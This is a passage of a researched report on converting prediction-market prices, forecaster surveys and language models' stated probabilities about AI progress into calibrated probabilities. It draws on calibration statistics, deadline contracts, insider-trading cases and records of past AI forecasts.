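| Polymarket question | Date of price | Price | Result |
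|---|---|---|---|
| Google first at the end of March 2026? | Late December 2025 | 74% | No |
| Google first at the end of June 2026? | Late December 2025 | 65% | No |
| Anthropic first at the end of April 2026? | Start of April 2026 | 54% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 released by the end of April 2026? | Late March 2026 | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 released by the end of June 2026? | Late March 2026 | 89% | Yes |

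Kalshi's AGI contracts pay if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. In early April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded Polymarket trades in Yes at 10.6 to 12 cents in May.

Some of these markets attract very little money. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five contracts on Arena scores in 2026, with a total volume of $95,000, while Polymarket's contracts on the top company for June 2026 had a volume of $22 million. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12 cents and OpenAI at 9 cents, on volumes of about $1,400 and $194, so a single small bet could have moved either price.

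### The record for technology contracts

Polymarket's Tech category, with 3,656 resolved contracts, is the nearest thing to a calibration record for AI. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed it along with the exchange's other subjects. The table shows buyers' average returns before fees, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What counts equally | Longshots (below 10 cents) | Favourites (90 cents or more) |
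|---|---|---|
| Every contract | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | +0.8% (0.5 to 1.2) |
| Every dollar | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) | +0.8% (0.2 to 1.5) |

This is the usual favourite–longshot bias, about as strong as in politics when every contract counts equally. But the Tech category includes more than AI, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report AI contracts separately. The Tech average could hide a difference between AI contracts and the rest, as the politics average hid differences within politics.

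The returns are also a poor guide to how far to correct a price. If buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 20% on average, it wins 4% of the time, and if buyers of a 95-cent contract earn 0.8%, it wins 95.8% of the time. Both figures imply a slope of only about 1.1. But across Polymarket as a whole, the largest errors were in the middle of the price range, where they implied a slope of about 1.6. If Tech is similar, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of nearly 80%, compared with 72% at a slope of 1.1.

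The settled AI contracts don't narrow this down much. The five prices in the first table have a mean Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from quoting 50% every time. But five prices are far too few to judge a market by, journalists chose them because they were newsworthy, and both of Google's losses had the same cause, Anthropic taking the lead in February.

The monthly leaderboard results have the same problem. DeFi Rate lists 15 Polymarket winners, from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight, and Google the last. The previous month's winner won again in 12 of 14 months, an apparent base rate of 86%. The same company was first three months later in 8 of 12 cases, and six months later in only 2 of 9. All these figures depend on two changes of leader, so the next change could alter them considerably.

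Even 100 independent questions wouldn't be enough for a precise correction. If all of them traded at 70 cents and the prices were calibrated, the share that resolved Yes would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A slope of 1.2 would raise the expected share by only 3.4 points.

### Yes and No prices that sum to more than $1

AI contracts can look as though they include a bookmaker's margin. In early 2026, Octagon AI listed these prices for Kalshi's AGI contracts:

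| OpenAI announces AGI | Yes | No | Sum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | $0.16 | $0.85 | $1.01 | 15.5% |
| Before 2028 | $0.28 | $0.73 | $1.01 | 27.5% |
| Before 2030 | $0.48 | $0.57 | $1.05 | 45.5% |

The excess over $1 is the spread. The 5-cent gap on "before 2030" may be wide only because few people have posted offers on a question that settles in 2029. No bookmaker set the gap or decided how to divide it between the two sides.

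The spread costs traders money. In May, one account bought about 15 Yes contracts on Polymarket's "before 2027" question at 12.0 cents each and soon sold them at 10.6 cents, losing about 12% even though there was no news between the two trades.

The midpoint is the natural starting point for a probability. The choice of conversion formula hardly matters here, because the proportional method would only change 45.5% to 45.7%. The spread gives no information about the slope. The "before 2030" contract has five times the spread of the other two, but that is no reason to think its midpoint is five times as biased.

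Rescaling is riskier when a market has many outcomes. Orrery's list for December included two contracts priced at 50 cents each, on "Company B" and "Company D", which were placeholders that nobody had traded. If the prices of the real companies summed to $1, including these two would double the total, and rescaling would halve every real company's probability. An analyst should drop untraded contracts before summing the prices.

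### Whether something will happen, and when

Release and AGI contracts usually have deadlines, so their prices reflect both whether the event will happen and when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines a "deadline ladder". It takes the price of the contract with the latest deadline as the probability that the event happens by then. Dividing the price of a contract with an earlier deadline by that price gives the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline, given that it happens by the latest one.

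Suppose that in January, a contract on a model being released by the end of June trades at 10 cents, and one for the end of December trades at 25 cents. These prices imply a 25% chance of a release by the end of December. If there is one, the chance that it comes by the end of June is 10/25, or 40%. The chance of a release in the second half of the year is 15%, which rises to 0.15/0.90, or 16.7%, if June ends without a release.

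The December contract should therefore fall from 25 cents to about 17 cents by July if nothing happens and no other news arrives. The fall doesn't show that the January price was too high. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, warns that the same effect can mislead studies of informed trading, because a price that drifts down before a late event can look as if traders were betting against the correct outcome.

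Fan and colleagues measured how much Polymarket prices reveal about whether an event will happen and when. They used 12,573 daily forecasts from 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. In forecasting whether the event would happen, prices had a log loss 28% lower than the base rate for events with similar deadlines. In forecasting timing, prices did 9% better (interval −7% to 26%) than a forecast that spread the market's own probability over the remaining days at a constant daily rate. About one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

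Almost all the timing information came from days when the event already looked more likely than not. When the contract with the latest deadline traded below 20 cents, prices predicted the date less accurately than the constant rate did. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for that day traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders correctly expected a strike but thought it would probably come later than it did.

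The two parts can also be scored on a single AI event, the release of GPT-5.5. In late March 2026, markets priced a release by the end of April at 58% and by the end of June at 89%, and OpenAI released it in April. With base-2 logarithms, the June price has a log loss of 0.17. The price ratio, 58/89, implied a 65% chance that the release would come by April if it came by June, with a log loss of 0.62. The two losses add up to 0.79, the log loss of the April price, and most of it came from uncertainty about the date. This is only one release, though, and the ladders that Fan and colleagues studied did not include AI. Companies plan model releases months ahead, so their timing may be easier to predict than the timing of a military strike.

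The AGI prices from April 2026 are close to what a constant annual chance of an announcement would give. If OpenAI made no announcement before 2027, the implied chance of one in 2027 was (0.26 − 0.15)/0.85, or 12.9%. If it made none before 2028, the implied chance over the next two years was (0.44 − 0.26)/0.74, or 24.3%, which is 13.0% a year. Traders therefore seem to have had no view about which of those years was more likely. The 15% for the rest of 2026 was higher than the 10% that the same rate gives over nine months. Traders may have expected an early announcement, or the shortest contract may have been a slightly overpriced longshot.

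Deadlines also complicate the recalibration formula, because it isn't obvious which price to correct. The table shows three ways of applying a slope of 1.3, close to the Intrade average, to the invented release.

| Correction | By June | By December | By June, if by December | July to December, if not by June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Each price separately | 5.4% | 19.3% | 28% | 14.7% |
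| December only, same timing | 7.7% | 19.3% | 40% | 12.6% |
| December only, constant rate | 10.2% | 19.3% | 53% | 10.2% |

All three use the same slope for December, but the probability for June ranges from 5.4% to 10.2%. Correcting each price separately lowers the estimated probability of an early release relative to a late one, although a slope fitted to single contracts provides no evidence about timing. Using different slopes for different horizons can make a release by the later deadline seem less likely than one by the earlier deadline, which is impossible. For example, if the June contract traded at 20 cents and needed no correction, and the December contract traded at 25 cents with a slope of 1.8, the corrected probabilities would be 20% for June and 12% for December.

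It seems better to correct the price of the contract with the latest deadline, then decide on the timing separately. Fan and colleagues' results favour a constant rate for unlikely events and the market's own timing for likely ones. They also used the same ladder of deadlines to estimate the chance of an event within seven days, with a Brier score of 0.033. Using the price of the nearest contract with a deadline at least seven days away scored 0.062, because that price includes the chance that the event happens after the seven days.

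Deadline contracts also make a market's accuracy look better than it is. Polymarket has reported that its prices were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before resolution. But 74% of its yes/no markets resolved No, so pricing every one of them below 50% would have been correct 74% of the time. In Fan and colleagues' data, only 56% of contracts on geopolitical events that happened traded at 50 cents or more the day before the first report. A record of prices on AI releases should therefore report accuracy separately for the releases that happened.

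### Money tied up until 2030

In April 2026, the AGI contract for the end of 2029 had almost four years to run. If money in that contract earned nothing while a bank paid 4% a year, the arithmetic in the section on models shows that a price of 44 cents would be compatible with any probability from 35% to 51%. For the "before 2027" contract at 15 cents, the range would be only 12.5% to 15.4%.

Only interest paid on open positions would narrow this range, because a trader who buys a contract gives up any interest paid on idle cash. Before correcting the price of a long-dated contract, an analyst therefore needs to check the exchange's current terms for that contract.

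Tied-up cash may not explain much of the bias. On some groups of Polymarket contracts, traders can back several outcomes with the same money because only one can win. If a shortage of cash kept longshots overpriced, buyers of longshots should have lost less in those groups. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they lost more, 7.8% compared with 5.9% elsewhere, when every contract counted equally. The gap was larger when every dollar counted equally. The groups cover different questions from the other contracts, so this doesn't prove that cash is irrelevant.

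### What counts as "best"

Arena's leaderboard has a style control setting that adjusts scores to account for features such as response length and formatting. The monthly contracts on both exchanges use the leaderboard with style control off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a parallel Polymarket contract for December 2025 that used the leaderboard with style control on. This contract and the monthly one could therefore have paid out on different companies.

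For December 2026, the two exchanges will also check the leaderboard at different times and break ties differently. Kalshi's official contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, set the check at 10 a.m. Eastern time. They use a rank that allows for uncertainty in the scores, so models with similar scores can share first place. Ties go to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket checks at noon and also breaks ties by score, but if the companies are still tied, the first in alphabetical order wins, so Anthropic would beat Google.

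More importantly, Polymarket traders bet on which company will lead the leaderboard, while Kalshi traders bet on which model will. On 24 November, the top three models were all Google's, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. If the second had overtaken the first, a bet on Google would still have won on Polymarket, but a bet on the first model would have lost on Kalshi.

Kalshi's contracts may also leave out the winner. In 3 of the 15 months on DeFi Rate's list (July, September and October 2026), all of Kalshi's contracts settled No. Because the contracts don't cover every possible winner, their fair prices sum to less than 1. If an unlisted model has a one in five chance of winning, the fair sum is 0.80, and rescaling the prices to sum to 1 would turn a correct 40% into 50%.

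Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets out another contract, which pays if a company has the top-ranked model on any day before a given date. Several companies can do this in turn, so the prices can correctly sum to more than 1. A tie for first doesn't count, so a day could have no winner.

Release contracts depend on definitions too. According to Struct, Polymarket's GPT-6 release contract requires a product with that name or one that people recognise as the successor to GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 doesn't count. A company's choice of name can therefore affect whether the contract pays.

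The gap between a contract's rules and the everyday meaning of its terms is widest for AGI. Kalshi's contract depends on what OpenAI announces. OpenAI could announce AGI when most researchers disagree, or decline to announce it when most researchers think it has arrived. Another company could also develop AGI first.

Recalibration can't close this gap, because it estimates how often contracts at a given price settle Yes under their own rules. Answering the everyday question takes two more probabilities. Suppose the corrected chance of an announcement by the end of 2029 is 44%. An analyst might think that such an announcement would have a 70% chance of being true, and that without one there would be a 10% chance that AGI exists by then. The chance of AGI is then 0.44 × 0.70 + 0.56 × 0.10, or 36%. The 70% and the 10% are invented, and no record of settled bets could supply them. An error in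 either could easily be larger than the difference between two conversion formulas.

### Bets by people who know the plans

Staff at AI companies know about releases before the public does, and some evidence suggests that a few have bet on them. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo summarised. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, according to the same Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

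In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Well-timed bets aren't proof of inside information, since people also guess release dates from public hints.

The largest case so far involves an AI company but not an AI contract. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on which people Google would name as the year's top trending searches, Fortune (2026) reported. These are allegations, and in September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss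 the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

Nechepurenko reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved deadline contracts. Contracts on model release dates fit that pattern well, because someone inside the company chooses the date. Leaderboard contracts are harder to exploit, because an employee may know that a strong model is coming but not how the public will vote or what competitors are about to release.

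Shin's model explains biased odds by the presence of insiders, but on a yes/no contract it gives the midpoint whatever the insider share, so it adds nothing to the correction. Its estimates of the insider share also look wrong. Applied to the AGI prices from early 2026, it puts the share at 1% for "before 2027" and 5% for "before 2030". Staff are far more likely to know about an announcement planned for the same year than about one in 2029, so the share should be higher for "before 2027". As with bookmakers' margins, the model attributes the whole spread to insiders, including the part that comes from thin trading.

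Shin's model also assumes a single bookmaker who takes every bet. On an exchange, traders who fear insiders can ask for a better price or withdraw their offers. Insider trading should therefore widen the spread before a likely release, but it needn't bias the midpoint in the way Shin's formula corrects.

Insiders can still make the recalibration formula fail on a particular contract. Suppose a release is a few days away and employees' bets have pushed its price from 20 to 35 cents. The price is now closer to the truth but still far too low, and a slope of 1.3 would lower it to 31%. An analyst who has noticed the jump might prefer to raise it, but Fan and colleagues' results don't support doing so as a rule. They tested whether recent buying by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing helped predict geopolitical events within three days. Adding these purchases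 to current prices improved the forecasts trivially at best. The result may not hold for model releases, where a few employees may know the exact date, but anyone who wants to add an insider correction to the price needs evidence that it would help.

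## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Too few AI contracts have settled to show whether their prices are consistently too high or too low. But people have forecast AI progress in surveys and tournaments since at least 2016, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. If forecasters regularly give milestones too low a chance, the recalibration formula needs a positive intercept rather than a slope above 1, because such a slope would push forecasts below 50% even lower.

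### Early contests and surveys

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran contests from 2021 to 2023 to forecast how well AI models would score on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. In 2022, models scored well above the forecasts on both. Even benchmark scores can be disputed. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in*, a review of the second year, objected to letting models use a calculator, because many competition problems become easy for anyone who can try 1,000 possible answers.

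Surveys of AI researchers had more mixed results. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by mid-2021, but Alexander counted all three as unmet. Such verdicts are partly subjective. When Levermore (2023) scored the same survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, changing the verdict on two milestones moved the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

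Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers. This time, Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey ended, although the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's count of nine to none is partly due to its timing. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. A fairer test uses the dates by which researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance. If the forecasts were calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would arrive by those dates, but eight already had.

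Alexander suggests that researchers tend to give a set number of years from the present whenever they are asked, such as six years for a task of medium difficulty. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone's forecast date moved back by three years between them. A six-year forecast made this way looks accurate if AI takes about six years to do the task, and far too cautious if AI can do it within months.

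The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 settled questions from a prize tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. It found no overall bias. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers were too high.

It also fitted a slope to 23 yes/no questions from an earlier Metaculus series on AI. In the notation used here, the slope is b = 2.1 (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9). Those forecasts showed no constant error and were probably too close to 50%, so extremizing might have improved them. The case against extremizing AI forecasts comes mainly from later results.

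### Four results from a 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled.

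The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that both groups assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table also shows what each probability becomes when its log-odds are multiplied by √3, or about 1.73, which is also the slope Le found for political contracts on Kalshi more than a month before closing.

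| Result | Superforecasters | After √3 | Domain experts | After √3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 1.2% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 8.4% | 43.5% | 38.9% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 2.9% | 24.6% | 15.7% |

Forecasters gave a range of possible scores and dates, and the table shows the probability they gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If they were calibrated, results would beat their median forecast half the time, and these probabilities would average about 50% over many questions. The averages should therefore be compared with 50%, not 100%, and the superforecasters' average was only 9.7%.

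Extremizing makes every forecast in the table worse. Applying the multiplier directly to a forecast of 9.7% lowers it to 2.1%, which raises the log loss from 2.3 to 3.9 if the event happens. A correction for the favourite–longshot bias has the same effect on any AI longshot, and even a slope of 1.3 would lower 9.7% to 5.2%.

Four results that all went the same way can't show that extremizing fails on average. Across the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened. Extremizing would have improved low forecasts for those events.

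The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Shifting these forecasts toward faster progress, by an amount estimated from the AI questions, would have made them less accurate.

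### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. The respondents were unusually confident in rapid progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
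|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

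Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and part of that error came from an outdated starting figure. Public concern about technology rose much less than forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

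Forecasters in the same survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would have changed the forecasts to 67%, 75% and 19%, and the much worse third forecast would have raised the average log loss from 0.72 to 0.79. Adding an intercept of 0.5 to the log-odds instead would have given 71%, 75% and 41%, for a log loss of 0.50, but any upward shift would have improved the score because all three ratings rose.

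### Forecasts for 2026

The next large set of forecasts was also too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that has answered monthly surveys since the summer of 2025. It includes computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some LEAP forecasts with what happened. Todd was on the panel and expected faster progress than most members, but still forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by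 the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such tasks took 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours.

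The biggest surprise was in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which people had solved only one. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that in December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would have lowered the panel's 2027 forecast from 10% to 2%.

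A market on the same achievement might not pay out yet. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030, and their median date was December 2035. The strict conditions may partly explain why that date is so late.

Extending a trend line did better in one case. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters' accuracy in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that this had probably happened. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date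 from 2024, so the models were not tested against today's superforecasters.

### Milestones that came late

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research becoming automated and leading to superintelligence within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion a few months later than in the scenario, though its revenue was slightly ahead.

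Bold public predictions have done badly too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. AI had not made radiologists obsolete by 2021, and the site did not accept that AI was writing 90% of code or had joined the workforce as agents by the predicted deadlines. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its record is weak evidence about typical forecasters. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

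Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Shifting those forecasts upward would have made them worse. Adoption can lag well behind what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster expects self-driving cars to spread slowly because companies face new regulations in each city.

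### How large an upward shift could be

Correcting a constant error has precedents. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy, and its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows their median forecasts beside a version adjusted for pessimism. The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how large an adjustment might be for AI forecasts. On the log-odds scale, the superforecasters' four probabilities average −2.49 and the experts' average −1.26. Calibrated forecasts would average about 0, so the implied intercepts are +2.49 and +1.26. The first would raise a forecast of 10% to 57%, and the second would raise it to 28%.

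Neither intercept is precise enough to use. If the four questions were independent, the standard error of each intercept would be about 0.9. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress. If their outcomes all reflected a single surprise about that pace, the standard error would be 1.8, and neither intercept would be clearly different from zero.

Later misses also share causes. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so that one judgment made several forecasts too low. The contests also shared some participants, including a commenter on Steinhardt's review who had taken part in both the contest and the 2022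 tournament.

The choice of questions also limits the evidence. Organisers ask about milestones that people find uncertain, and leave out those that almost everyone considers certain or impossible. An intercept estimated from such benchmark questions may be far too large for a contract trading at 2 cents.

Forecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving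 before 2029. An analyst who adds the shift estimated from 2022 forecasts to these newer ones may correct for the same mistake twice.

But forecasters' own adjustments haven't reliably removed the error. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were roughly right, and the LEAP forecasts that followed were too low. For questions about whether AI will reach a technical milestone by a deadline, past results give good reason not to lower the probabilities of longshots and some reason to raise them slightly. An intercept of 0.5, for example, would raise 10% to 15%. These reasons are weaker for adoption and robotics, where forecasts have been about right or too optimistic.

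Contracts on which company will have the best model don't need this shift. Faster progress doesn't raise every company's chances at once, and adding the same intercept to all their probabilities would only make them sum to more than 1.

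## Experiments on the probabilities that language models state

When no market or tournament covers a question about AI, an analyst can ask a language model for a probability. That probability also needs correcting, but the direction of the error depends on the task, the wording of the prompt and the model's training.

### Ways to ask for a number

Some prompts ask for an answer and a confidence at the same time. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a whole-number confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) instead had the model answer first, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

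Forecasting prompts are about the event instead. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists all of a market's outcomes in one prompt and asks for a probability for each. The prompt requires each probability to be between 0 and 1 but doesn't require them to sum to 1.

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages all the numbers a model might write, weighting each by its token probability. If a model would write 60% seven times out of ten and 70% the other three, the estimate is 63%.

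This average can take values that the model would rarely write. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 960 yes/no questions about short texts. The model wrote only eight different probabilities, and 70.1% of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05. Recalibration can adjust 0.95 to another probability, but two questions that both got 0.95 will still share the same one.

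### Confidence that an answer is correct

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Influences on LLM Calibration* that Tian and colleagues (2023) found written confidence to be generally better calibrated than token probabilities. Matta and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2024) for the finding that written confidence is sensitive to the prompt.

Later tests have been less favourable. Xia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating confidence on 12 models and four sets of factual questions, and asking the model to write its confidence won the fewest comparisons. Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen model reported near-certainty on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, whether or not its answers were right.

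Shen's results show that stated confidence can depend little on ability. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to this nearly constant level of confidence.

The correction depends on how hard the questions are. Qwen2.5-7B got 88% of school science questions right but only 69% on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. The best slope was 1.03 for the science questions, which would change a stated 90% to 91%, and 0.11 for TruthfulQA, which would change it to 56%.

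Some cases also need an intercept. The smallest model got 22% of the TruthfulQA questions right while stating high confidence. A positive slope can't move a probability from above 50% to below it, so the best slope alone still left an average calibration error of 28 percentage points. Adding an intercept reduced the error to 6 points.

### The probability of a future event

Some researchers have reported the opposite error in forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* describes models as hedging towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 often gets a forecast of 0.6. Correcting that example would take a slope of 4.3, far more than the √3 the system applies.

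The report also prints two reasoning traces as examples of hedging, but they are weak evidence. In the first, a model estimated from past months that a bond index had a 61% chance of rising, and it forecast 60%. The index rose, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low. The second trace does show hedging, but only by one percentage point. The model first gave a swimming record a 98% chance of surviving, then lowered that to 97%, explicitly to "hedge" against unknown risks.

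The wording of a prompt can reverse the error. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident when asked directly. With a narrative prompt, which sets the forecast in a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A slope leaves 50% unchanged, so correcting that error would take an intercept of about 1.4.

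Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 resolved Kalshi questions and concluded that all of them were overconfident. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, followed by a number from 0 to 100 for the chance of "yes". A model that answered "no" should therefore usually have given a number below 50, but the published tables show that most models didn't.

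| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes", and three of the other models seem to have done so part of the time. The Brier scores treat a confident "no" from these four models as a confident "yes", so they are a poor measure of how well the models forecast. Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning harms calibration depends largely on GPT-5.2's score. If GPT-5.2's numbers are read as confidence in its answers, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much less so than the Brier score suggests.

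Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the scale as instructed, so its results are the most useful. Events that it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events that it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time. Fitting the recalibration formula to its ten published groups of forecasts gives a slope of 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.09, and an intercept of −0.28. The fitted formula would turn 90% into 68% and 10% into 21%. The model was overconfident on these questions, so extremizing would have made its forecasts worse.

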